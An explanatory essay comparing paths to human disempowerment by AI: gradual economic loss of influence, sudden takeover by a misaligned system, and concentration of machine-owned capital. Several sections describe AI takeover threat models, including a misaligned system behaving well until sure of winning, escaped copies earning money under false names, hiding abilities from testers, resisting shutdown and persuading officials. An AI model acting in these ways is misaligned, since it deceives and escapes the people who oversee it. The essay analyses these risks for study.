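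This might happen through changes in tax revenue. Suppose a country's income is 100, with 60 in wages taxed at a third and 40 in profits taxed at a quarter. The government collects 20 from wages and 10 from profits, so if workers stop working it loses two-thirds of its revenue. Now suppose AI raises income to 300 and wages fall to 30. At the same tax rates, the government collects 10 from wages and 67.5 from profits, more than twice as much in total. It could easily support everyone, but only about an eighth of its revenue now comes from wages, so a general strike would do it little harm.

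*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, applies the comparison to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is doubtful for the two Gulf states, which give their citizens free schooling and health care. Saudi and Omani citizens have little say in who governs them, which fits Kulveit's argument better than poverty does. The paper argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But the tax would make the state depend on AI companies for its money, so the revenue could pay for people's incomes without restoring their influence.

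*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that monarchs or a few oligarchs often control mineral-rich economies, and that these countries typically have low labour shares, wide gaps in wealth and poor records on democratic freedom. Norway, the usual exception, is an oil-rich democracy that invests the profits in a state fund, which plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Income from a resource therefore does not force a government to neglect its people.

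Norway is only a partial test, though. It had been a democracy for decades before it found oil in the late 1960s, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Its history suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they can survive when the state no longer needs workers. Many of the other oil states had weak institutions before they found oil, so it is hard to tell how much harm the oil did.

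The AI case could also turn out better or worse than any oil state. Rich democracies would start with courts, elections and a free press, and their citizens would own some of the companies that earn the income. But even an oil monarchy needs human soldiers, police and engineers, and AI could replace them too. The comparison makes it believable that a government might neglect people it does not need, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

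### If robots could own and vote

In the accounts so far, people keep legal ownership of most property. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine what might happen if machines could legally own property too. They classify by intent, asking who, if anyone, meant to cause the deaths in futures where all or nearly all people are killed. This scenario is the one in which nobody did, and they present it as possible but avoidable.

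In 2026 AI systems take over business correspondence in many sectors. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and eventually make up perhaps 2 per cent of the humans and humanoids on the streets of big cities. They are patient listeners, and people begin to think of them as friends. By 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether robots are an enslaved race, and many robots argue for their own equality because people have trained or asked them to. More and more places grant robots rights. Politicians all but promise to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, and some countries later let AI systems hold office.

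In 2030, fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge to give their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do almost every remaining job better than people and become the world's main producers and consumers. Stock markets rise on the profits of industries where robots serve other robots. People become a minority of customers, and then of voters.

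In more and more regions, it then becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure than to grow food. Food becomes scarce, and in some places pollution that does not affect machines poisons people. People protest, but they do not have enough money or votes to matter. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve within a few years.

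The scenario combines the competition for land that Korinek describes with the loss of political influence that Kulveit describes, and shows why the two together would be worse than either alone. People outbid for food could normally ask their government to step in, but here the government answers mainly to robots. The scenario leaves out what happened to the owners of the farmland, who would presumably have received a high price for it. It also assumes that many countries give robots voting and property rights within about three years, which is very little time for such a large change. Without those rights, the robots' income would go to their owners, and the danger would be that a few people held nearly everything.

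### Whether AI could also strengthen voters and owners

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of company for holding AI agents responsible for what they do, responds briefly to the worry about disempowerment. It argues that governments could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs, and that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Barnett makes a related point, that the law already protects individuals from a society far stronger than they are. Kulveit and colleagues would accept that people keep these rights on paper, but they claim that rights lose their force when institutions can do without the people who hold them, so pointing to the right to vote does not answer their argument.

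A better reply, which several critics made in online discussions of the paper, is that AI would also work for voters and shareholders. If AI systems did what their users wanted, a shareholder could ask one whether a proposed change to a company would leave her powerless, and vote against it if so. People could also have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today. This would not require anyone to be public-spirited, because powerful people seldom give up power willingly. The critics were more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power, or that the AI systems would secretly not do what their users wanted.

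Kulveit answered that this overestimates how much control individuals have even now. In his view, a prime minister or chief executive mostly serves the institution's growth or survival, and most AI systems would serve institutions too. He imagined a citizen whose AI adviser confirms that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would help, but declines to explain how to bring one about because that would be illegal.

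Another defender of the paper offered a thought experiment in which two teams of people and AI systems compete. One team asks its AI systems to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other asks for the same, but on condition that the people stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would survive but that its people would no longer run it.

This result depends on how much human control slows a firm's growth. If a firm grows 10 per cent a year without human control and 8 per cent with it, the firm without human control is only 20 per cent larger after ten years and two and a half times as large after fifty. Voters would then have decades to notice and pass a law that applied to both kinds of firm. If human control stopped growth altogether, the gap would reach two and a half times within ten years. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the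 effect of human control probably differs a great deal between, say, a fighter drone and a pension fund.

Property would also matter more than it does now. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but people who live entirely on investments would have no other income, so they would depend much more on a government's willingness to enforce their claims.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would let this happen quietly. He objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American film and television writers won rules on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. The workers AI threatens are often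 skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries also differ so much in law and politics that a single worldwide loss of control seems unlikely to him.

Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less believable, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since the machine-breakers did not stop the machines. He expects that resistance could lead to serious conflict between people who depend on AI companies and people who have lost out because of them. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt only in passing and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

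The British monarchy is a similar case of power leaving its formal owner without a change of title, though it also involved a good deal of force. Kulveit noted that much of British government still happens in the king's name, though the king has almost no say, and that the tax office descends from medieval customs collectors who actually worked for the crown. A critic replied that this transfer was hardly peaceful. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others.

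*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post on the paper, argues that none of this is enough. It says people probably would not survive for long after voluntarily handing over more and more power, even if the AI systems did what each user asked. Its author knows of no good solution.

### Models and evidence from 2025 and 2026

There are few direct tests of the argument, and most of them are models. A model can show what follows from its assumptions but not whether they are true.

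*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and machines as AI improves. In one case, every firm employs both and slowly reduces its share of people, until hiring a person is not worthwhile even at the lowest wage anyone would accept. In the other, some firms already use only machines and others only people. A small improvement in AI can then put all the all-human firms out of business at once, because machine production becomes cheaper. In the paper's numerical example, this happens as two measures of the AI systems' ability rise from 1 to 1.2, compared with 1.1 for people. Steady progress and ordinary competition could therefore cause a sudden loss of jobs, leaving voters less time to respond than the word "gradual" suggests.

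Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates the political side of this loss of control. In this model, AI systems that compete for attention push governments towards visible crises and away from slow problems. The experts who could foresee slow problems leave or move to emergency work, and AI systems keep applying values that people have since outgrown. Human capacity to govern falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. It still does so if people can formally challenge AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for important but dull problems, but it takes 25 to 35 years.

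These dates deserve little weight. Sahoo's equations assume the feedback loops that the paper argues for, so the simulation shows how fast such loops would run, not whether they exist in real governments. His finding that the usual safeguards only delay the loss of control comes from the same equations. He proposes stronger measures, such as constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate over some decisions themselves, even though this would be slower.

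The evidence from real use is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at how people use AI chatbots and identifies exchanges that could distort their picture of reality or lead them to judgements that are not really their own. Following a chatbot's advice does not count by itself. The study distinguishes this from the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is more permanent and affects whole institutions. It also predicts that people will first compete with teams that combine people and AI systems, and only later with AI systems working alone.

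Measuring the loss of institutional control would require different data, such as how often boards overrule an AI recommendation, or whether a firm could still operate if it switched off its AI systems. Some researchers have proposed a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much influence people are losing. Others suggest training AI models only on text from before a given date, such as 1950, and checking whether they can forecast the social changes that followed. Both projects are at an early stage.

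## The view that AI systems would seize power before they could buy it

In the accounts so far, AI systems gain income over years, and what happens to people depends on what those systems buy and who still makes the decisions. But an AI system able to earn most of the world's income might also be able to take what it wanted without paying. It might reach that point while AI's share of income was still tiny, because a coup or a cyberattack does not require a large share of world output. The seizure would then come before AI systems could buy the world's land and power stations.

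### How a lead of a few months could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace (2014) summarised his argument for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. Bostrom says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other strengths are enough for complete world domination. Whether any project gets one depends on how far ahead of the next it is. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead, which rarely lets anyone rule the world. He argued that AI could be different because, if progress keeps speeding up, the same lead in months can become an enormous lead in ability.

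Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other. Each project's systems double in ability after 12 months, again after 6 more, then after 3, and so on.

| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 22½ | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |
| 23¼ | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 times |

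If the doubling time stayed at 12 months, the leader would remain 1.4 times as able. So the argument works only if doubling times shrink a lot and the leader's ideas don't leak in the meantime.

The advantage also has to stay concentrated. Grace points out that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without any one of them having a decisive lead, if many owners ran them for different purposes. New technologies usually spread to many owners and uses.

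Bostrom thought an AI system would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive lead. As Tomasik notes, the United States did not destroy the Soviet Union in the several years after 1945 when it alone had nuclear weapons. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that a government will not risk its own destruction for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but an AI system that weighs only expected gains might. Whether such a system could expect to gain from seizing power is a separate dispute.

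People might also want a decisive lead for themselves. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* treats superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, as a matter of national security. A country can fall behind in one or two technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, and still keep the military balance, but according to the essay, it could not if it fell behind in superintelligence.

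### Dung's argument

The philosopher Leonard Dung has turned the worry about takeover into a formal argument, which concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most likely through extinction. It has five steps:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it tried.
2. If they can build it, they will, because it is worth a great deal to companies and armies.
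3. If they build it, some of these systems will be misaligned, which means that they pursue goals their designers did not intend.
4. If some are misaligned, at least one will try to disempower humanity, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. If one tries, it will succeed.

Step 5 adds little uncertainty to the other four, since Dung calls a system capable of something only if it would succeed when it tried. Someone who gives each of those four an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 41 per cent for all four together. At 90 per cent each, the result is 66 per cent. Dung regards such a figure as a minimum, because people could also lose power in other ways.

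Step 3 is probably the most contested. Dung argues that designers cannot list everything people care about, and that a system which behaves well in training may behave differently in a new situation. Developers now find such faults by trial and error, but they might get only one try with a system that could disempower humanity. Such a system would also have a reason to behave well until it was sure of winning, so developers might never get a warning from a weaker system's failed attempt.

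Dung thinks AI could take over without being superintelligent if it surpassed people in a few fields that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy, scientific research or persuasion. These systems would not tire, and whoever had enough computing power to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. A takeover could therefore come early, because AI could master these fields long before it could fit pipes or look after the elderly.

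But a deadline of 2100 leaves plenty of time for the gradual path. Even if the ratio of AI income to other income doubled only every four years, AI would earn half of world income by about 2066. Dung's conclusion would still be true if AI systems bought most of the world first and seized the rest in 2090.

Dung and Bostrom also rely on opposite assumptions about how ideas spread. Bostrom's leader needs to keep its advances to itself, while Dung expects methods to leak and computing to get cheaper until many countries and companies can build such systems and at least one of them makes a mistake. An online critic of Dung's paper replied that the ability needed to take over the world rises with everyone else's technology. Inventing a gun does not make someone a ruler if all the neighbours have guns too. On this view, a misaligned system that appeared in such a world would face many others with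 a stake in stopping it. Dung answered that every later system would also have to be either well behaved or successfully contained, which he did not consider very safe.

### The point of no return and the growth of output

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that people will probably lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI before world economic growth visibly speeds up. He calls this the point of no return. It could come well before any open seizure of power, and it would probably be a period rather than a single day.

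Kokotajlo reasons that advances in AI would lead to both faster growth and loss of control, each after its own delay. To speed up the whole economy, firms would have to design new products, build factories and replace workers in many jobs with AI that costs less than they do. Seizing power might require only one system with a few unusual skills. Kokotajlo imagines one that costs $1 million a day to run. No firm would use it for bookkeeping, but a political faction might pay for it as a strategist. Running it for a year would cost $365 million, about 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn in a year.

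Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system might gain power without winning a war or an election, simply by persuading officials that its makers' safety methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying this already. He also lists cases that don't involve a scheming AI, such as AI persuasion tools damaging public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on a response.

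The *Takeoff speeds report*, a long study of how quickly AI might transform the economy, gives some support for the delay. In its model, if the supply of mental work rose without limit while machinery and technology stayed the same, output would rise only about fourfold, because thinking alone does not build things such as houses. The study describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned system takes over by force. New technologies can also reduce output at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how steam engines, electric dynamos and computers required costly reorganisation before they raised output.

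Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start growing much faster until about 1850. One reader objected that growth had already sped up in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 per cent between 1700 and 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. The exchange suggests that the leading country's output is a better warning sign than world output.

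Kokotajlo also says the point of no return could instead come years after growth speeds up. His more modest claim, that economic output is an unreliable guide to when people lose control, is better supported than his guess about which comes first.

### Why the economy might change first

Paul Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the world, including its economy, before anyone builds a system that could take over. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he traces the disagreement over takeoff speed mostly to what happens before that point. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano nevertheless gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

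Most of the historical evidence supports gradual change. World output doubled in the roughly 19 years up to 2019, and the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that every doubling since 1913 took more than half as long as the one before. Going from a 19-year doubling straight to a one-year doubling would be a far bigger jump, though something similar plausibly happened when farming began.

In a reply to Bostrom for Grace's reading group, Christiano also argued that a small group with a better technology normally sells or leases it, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world by itself, and he estimated that even that would give it only a modest fraction of world output.

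The budgets have since grown. OpenAI's revenue and losses in the third quarter of 2026 imply that it was spending about $84 billion a year. To reach the $10 trillion implied by Christiano's example, it would need to become about 120 times as productive. That would still be an enormous increase, but Christiano's objection applied much more strongly to the small teams of 2014.

Tomasik doubts that such a leap would be sudden. Bostrom had suggested that one missing insight could unlock dramatic progress, or that a system might pass a threshold and suddenly absorb everything on the internet. Tomasik replied that the most important advances in machine learning had cut error rates by perhaps half, and that neural networks had improved in many stages. He argued that a system that reads as well as a ten-year-old would come after one that reads as well as a six-year-old, and developers would already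 have fed the internet to the weaker system. This argument has held up well, since developers trained language models on huge amounts of web text while the models still made childish mistakes.

Bostrom also expected a surge of money and researchers once a system reached human level. Tomasik thought the surge would come earlier, because companies and armies would not ignore an AI that was almost as able as a person. The hyperscalers' heavy spending in 2025, when AI still did a small part of the world's work, fits his prediction. Early spending leaves less new money to cause a jump later.

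The argument from self-improvement is harder to dismiss. Tomasik argued that a human-level AI system would have to improve something as clever as itself, whereas people now improve machines much less able than they are. But he accepted that digital minds have one great advantage because they can run fast and copy themselves. A system that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. Its slightly weaker rivals would have the same advantage, though, and could help people respond. In the 2010 "flash crash", an automatic circuit breaker stopped a spiral of computer trading that was too fast for people to follow.

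Tomasik's replies suggest that a sudden jump in ability is less likely, but they do not rule out a takeover. He thinks an AI with only human-level ability might take over by spreading copies of itself over the internet and gaining control of infrastructure.

### The record since 2024

Both sides expect AI to affect total output late, so the fact that world output is still growing at about 3 per cent a year is not evidence against either. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it hardly changes the total.

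In the projection where the ratio of AI income to other income doubles every year, world growth would not pass 5 per cent until 2032, when AI's share of income had reached 6 per cent, and would pass 20 per cent in 2035. World output would complete a four-year doubling in 2036 and would not double within a single year until about 2041, so this path would pass Christiano's test. It would fail the test if AI income suddenly grew much faster. For example, if AI had 1.6 per cent of world income in 2030 and its income grew 100-fold within a year, world output would more than double in that year.

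The *Takeoff speeds report* offers no straightforward way to measure what all AI systems together can do, so the available figures describe what goes into them and how much people use them. Installed computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months, while Americans still did only about 1.4 per cent of tasks with AI in mid-2026. One would expect this gap if Kokotajlo were right, but such gaps are normal for a young technology, and ability depends on more than computing power. The sales figures look more like Christiano's picture, since several companies are earning large sums from imperfect systems instead of keeping them secret.

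On Christiano's view, AI revenue would have to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth. The current $131 billion run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to double a little over six times to reach even $10 trillion. That would take just over four years at OpenAI's recent pace, or more than six if sales doubled every year. If someone built an AI before 2030 that could take over the world, there would hardly be time for the economic transformation that Christiano expects to come first. So how likely a sudden takeover seems depends a lot on how soon one expects such AI.

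### The two paths compared

| | Gradual path | Sudden takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Several years to more than a century | Minutes to a few years |
| Warning signs | Higher rents, a falling labour share, more income for AI | Deception, escapes, one project pulling away, or nothing at all |
| Reversibility | Possible by law for a long time, at a growing cost | Possible mainly before it succeeds |
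| Who consents | Buyers and sellers, but not everyone their deals affect | Nobody except accomplices |
| What people are left with | Legal rights and perhaps wealth, with less influence | Whatever the new rulers allow |
| What helps | Taxes, ownership rules, competition law | Security, alignment, control of the strongest systems |

Seizing power and buying it gradually could take similar amounts of time. In AI Impacts' summary, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On the gradual path, if AI income doubled every year relative to all other income, AI's share would rise from 10 to 50 per cent in a little over three years, and most governments would face only one election in that time.

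This also limits how far people could reverse the gradual path. A parliament can tax rent or forbid a sale, but to recover land that AI-run companies already own, it would have to buy it back or expropriate it, and expropriation would make other owners worry about their own property. Once a takeover succeeded, people would no longer have these options. Before then, they might be able to stop it by switching off the right machines, which would cost far less than buying back half a country's farmland.

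Consent is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. On the gradual path, a landlord can lease a field to a data-centre builder without the consent of the tenant who has to leave, while a seizure can attract willing helpers. Commenters on Grace's post discussed how a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century. Many local rebels joined the Spaniards, expecting to be in a good position afterwards. Kokotajlo argued in that discussion that an AI takeover might likewise look like a war between human factions, with an AI system advising one of them.

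Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three ways people could lose power. Under domination, AI systems actually use illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to get food and shelter or build a good life. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. The gradual path leads most directly to disenfranchisement, and Hanson's comfortable retirees might experience nothing worse. The gradual path would also lead to incapacitation if rents rose beyond what people could pay. A takeover could cause all three at once.

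Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He leaves open whether every kind of disempowerment would be bad. The critic of Dung's paper similarly objected that Dung's definition of disempowerment did not clearly distinguish people who receive less than 1 per cent of world income but live very well from people who live in permanent poverty and oppression. Dung replied that he mainly meant oppression or extinction.

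Seizure and purchase also need different remedies. A tax on rent would not stop an AI system from stealing, and a perfectly obedient AI could still outbid a family for their farm on behalf of the AI's owner. Governments could therefore prevent one and fail to prevent the other. Security and alignment have to work before the first dangerous system runs, whereas a tax can start low and rise later.

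Competition law could make a decisive lead less likely by stopping one company from pulling far ahead. But if it let many more companies build the strongest systems, more of them would have to get alignment right. Merging the leading projects would have the opposite effects and would give great power to whoever controlled the merged project. One commenter on Grace's post noted that governments would find it easier to take over the most successful projects than to ban every small one, which might tempt them into a race.

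A few measures would help against both a sudden seizure of power and a gradual purchase of it. If governments knew who ran the largest data centres and could shut them down, they could interrupt an attempted takeover and also enforce a tax or a limit on energy use. If firms kept people able to run the business without AI, they would be harder to coerce, and people could more easily regain control of them.

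### Mixed paths

An AI system could also obey the law until it had bought what it needed to break it. Suppose AI systems run a firm that earns $50 billion a year and spend a tenth of it on robot factories, satellite links and security contractors. Each purchase is legal and has a plausible business reason. After ten years the firm has spent $50 billion on things that would also help it to seize a country. It would become too late to stop the AI systems at some point during those years, well before anyone used force.

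In a comment on Grace's post, Christiano doubted that wealth would turn into force so easily. He thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also needs large investments in people and equipment. He also thought it much more likely that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would steal the world's resources without serious consequences. This is reassuring as long as people still run the armies and police, but Christiano later described a scenario in which the armed forces are automated. Another commenter compared a likely strategy to that of the Italian mafia, which runs lawful businesses, controls some of the police and destroys other officers' ability to work together.

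A modest lead might also become decisive without any jump in ability. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo, who admits he is no historian, claims that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If change were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Leads of that length are not unusual among technology projects today.

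He then explains how a project could keep such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose other researchers publish 100 advances a year, which everyone can use. The leading project makes another 12 a year and the runner-up makes another 10, and each keeps its own secret. After five years the leader has 560 advances to draw on and the runner-up has 550. The gap grows every year, though the leader makes only about a tenth of all advances.

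A lead of 560 to 550 would not be enough to conquer anyone, however. The mechanism becomes dangerous only if each advance makes the next one quicker, as in Bostrom's argument. Kokotajlo assumes this would happen and secrets would not leak much faster than they do now. Soviet spies worked inside the American atomic bomb project, yet the Soviet Union built its own bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or AI system would gain the ability to take over at 30 per cent or more, even in the kind of future Christiano describes.

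Recent finances partly support him. He expected investors to fund years of losses, citing the AI company DeepMind, which was losing something like $1 billion a year. OpenAI's operating loss in one quarter of 2026 was about ten times that. But OpenAI sells its systems to the public, which lets rivals study them and makes it harder for the company to work in secret.

AI systems could also get some of what they want by breaking the law, without trying to seize power. Korinek's computer virus is the simplest case. Suppose 1,000 copies of an escaped AI system rent servers under false names and do online work. Each earns $50,000 a year and pays $40,000 for its servers. Together they keep $10 million a year, which they own in practice but not in law. That is far too little to alarm a government, but if it doubled every year, it would pass $10 billion in ten years.

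Such a system would use methods like those of a takeover but move at about the pace of the gradual path. Better security might prevent the first escape, but after that, containing the system would depend on banks, tax offices and server companies checking who their customers are. People could live with a small amount of this, as they do with human fraud. It would be much more dangerous if the copies cooperated, or if so many businesses relied on them that nobody wanted to shut them down.

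### What would show which path the world is on

No single observation would settle the matter, but several would favour one path over the other:

- **Growth in output.** The *Takeoff speeds report* measures takeoff by the time it takes for growth to rise from 5 to 20 per cent a year. World output last grew by more than 5 per cent in 2006, leaving aside recoveries from slumps. Several years of growth between those figures, with people still able to overrule the machines, would support Christiano.
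- **AI revenue.** Sales of trillions of dollars a year, spread across many companies, would fit the gradual path. If AI systems became able to do most research while sales were still in the hundreds of billions, an early takeover would look more likely.
- **The gap between projects.** Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet", keeping their advances to themselves while investors or governments pay the bills. A company might also hold back a system because it was unsafe, so the more telling sign would be a lead that kept growing.
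- **The behaviour of AI systems.** Systems that hid abilities from their testers, copied themselves without permission or resisted being switched off would make a takeover more likely. A lack of such incidents would be weaker evidence, because a capable system might be waiting.
- **Ownership.** Land and company registers could show whether firms run by AI were buying farmland, mines and power stations, and whether people still received the profits. This would be the most direct evidence of the gradual path.

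Total output is the easiest of these to observe but probably the slowest to react. In the projection with yearly doublings, world growth would still be below 5 per cent at the end of 2031, when AI sales would exceed $4 trillion.

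## The view that the income stays with the people who own the machines

The firm in the earlier example sells $100 million of AI work a year and pays its shareholders the $50 million left after wages, electricity and rent. On the ownership view, profits would still go to the owners if AI produced half of the world's income. AI systems would be capital, like lorries and looms, and the worry would be how unevenly people own them. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for this view in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025).

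### Why capital has needed workers

Their title answers the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book argued that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Machines needed workers, so when the rich piled up equipment, each extra piece earned less, and each worker, now better equipped, earned more. What happened to capital's share depended on which change was larger:

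capital income ÷ wage income = (machines ÷ workers) × (return on a machine ÷ wage)

If the number of machines per worker doubles and the return on a machine falls from one tenth of the wage to one twenty-fifth, capital income falls by a fifth relative to wages. If the return falls only to one fifteenth of the wage, capital income rises by a third relative to wages.

Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their machines per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United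 States. In rich countries capital's share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

Industries that look automated still rely on people further back in the supply chain. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that capital receives only about half of the income from American computers and electronics once one counts the work that went into the parts and machines.

Under full automation, an extra robot would still be useful no matter how many there already were, so robot owners' share of income would rise towards 100 per cent.

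Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. A machine has to earn the return savers demand for waiting to spend their money, perhaps 3 per cent a year, plus the value it loses. AI hardware might lose 30 per cent a year, because next year's model is better. Capital could outgrow wages for ever only if each additional machine returned more than about 33 per cent a year, no matter how many already existed. Otherwise the stock of machines would eventually stop growing, with capital taking perhaps 70 or 80 per cent of income.

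The obsolescence argument is weaker than it looks, because the 33 per cent applies to a machine's price, and the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones cheaper. If the price of a robot that does a given job falls from $100 to $70, the yearly return its owner needs falls from $33 to $23. Albrecht's other point, that a shortage of something like land could eventually lower returns, is harder to answer.

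But a capital share of 80 per cent would already cause most of the inequality that Trammell and Patel fear, since wages would have fallen from about 60 per cent of income to 20 per cent. Trammell clarified in January 2026 that "full automation" in the essay did not mean that nobody works. People might still work, and even earn very high wages, as long as the things people value did not require their labour.

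### From a high capital share to a few large fortunes

In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of American households held 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households owned, the next 9 per cent held 39 per cent, and the poorer half held 1 per cent. If all income went to people in proportion to the stock they own, the poorer half would receive on average a fiftieth of the mean income. The economy would have to grow fiftyfold before they received what the average American does now, which would take about 24 years at 18 per cent annual growth.

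Many of these households own something, usually part of a house, but Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is worse suited to an automated economy than almost any other asset. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building or from having other people nearby, neither of which a robot factory needs.

If everyone then saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, inequality would settle at a high level. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for American income before taxes and benefits is 0.42, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an example of where the coefficient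 might settle.

They don't expect it to settle, though, because richer people tend to save more and to earn more on what they save. A large investor can afford better advice and can buy into young companies before the public can. The proportion of American corporate capital in privately held firms rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. (By the June interview Trammell was more relaxed about this. He expected the leading AI companies to list their shares before long, and AI to cut the cost of doing so.)

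Small differences in saving have large effects over time. In this illustration, which is not a forecast, all income comes from machines that return 20 per cent a year. Patient owners start with a tenth of the wealth and reinvest nine-tenths of what they earn, so their wealth grows by 18 per cent a year. Everyone else reinvests half, so their wealth grows by 10 per cent.

| Years | Patient owners' share of all wealth | Everyone else's wealth compared with the start |
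| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 20 | 31% | 7 times |
| 50 | 79% | 117 times |
| 100 | 99% | 13,800 times |

The patient owners hold half of everything after 31 years. If they also earned 25 per cent while others earned 20, they would reach half in 20 years.

Three things interrupt this process today: returns fall as capital accumulates, young people without capital earn wages and save some of them, and heirs squander fortunes. The first two would end with full automation. Trammell and Patel think the third could weaken too. Family trusts already let people leave money to descendants who are not allowed to spend it quickly, and AI trustees might be easier to bind to a policy than human ones. American law requires foundations to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20 per cent would still grow by about 15 per cent a year.

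Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2014, for a more basic reason than saving rates. He began with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today controls what those resources produce tomorrow. There, patient people end up with nearly everything, and the division of resources then stops changing. He argued that the real world differs mainly because its most important resource is people, and no matter how much of the world someone owns, they cannot own the next generation or decide what it will want.

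Machines would be different, because whoever builds them can own them and, Christiano expected, choose what they pursue. When he wrote about who controls a resource, he meant which values direct its use, such as a religion, an ethical theory or one politician's self-interest. With machines doing the work, a fortune could serve the same values for as long as the machines ran. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's resources soon after human-level AI arrived might still have 1 per cent a very long time later. Christiano called this plausible but very far from certain.

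His argument holds only if owners can reliably set their machines' goals. If training sometimes produces systems that seek influence for themselves, as Christiano later feared, the division of wealth could still become permanent, but with machines holding a large part of the wealth.

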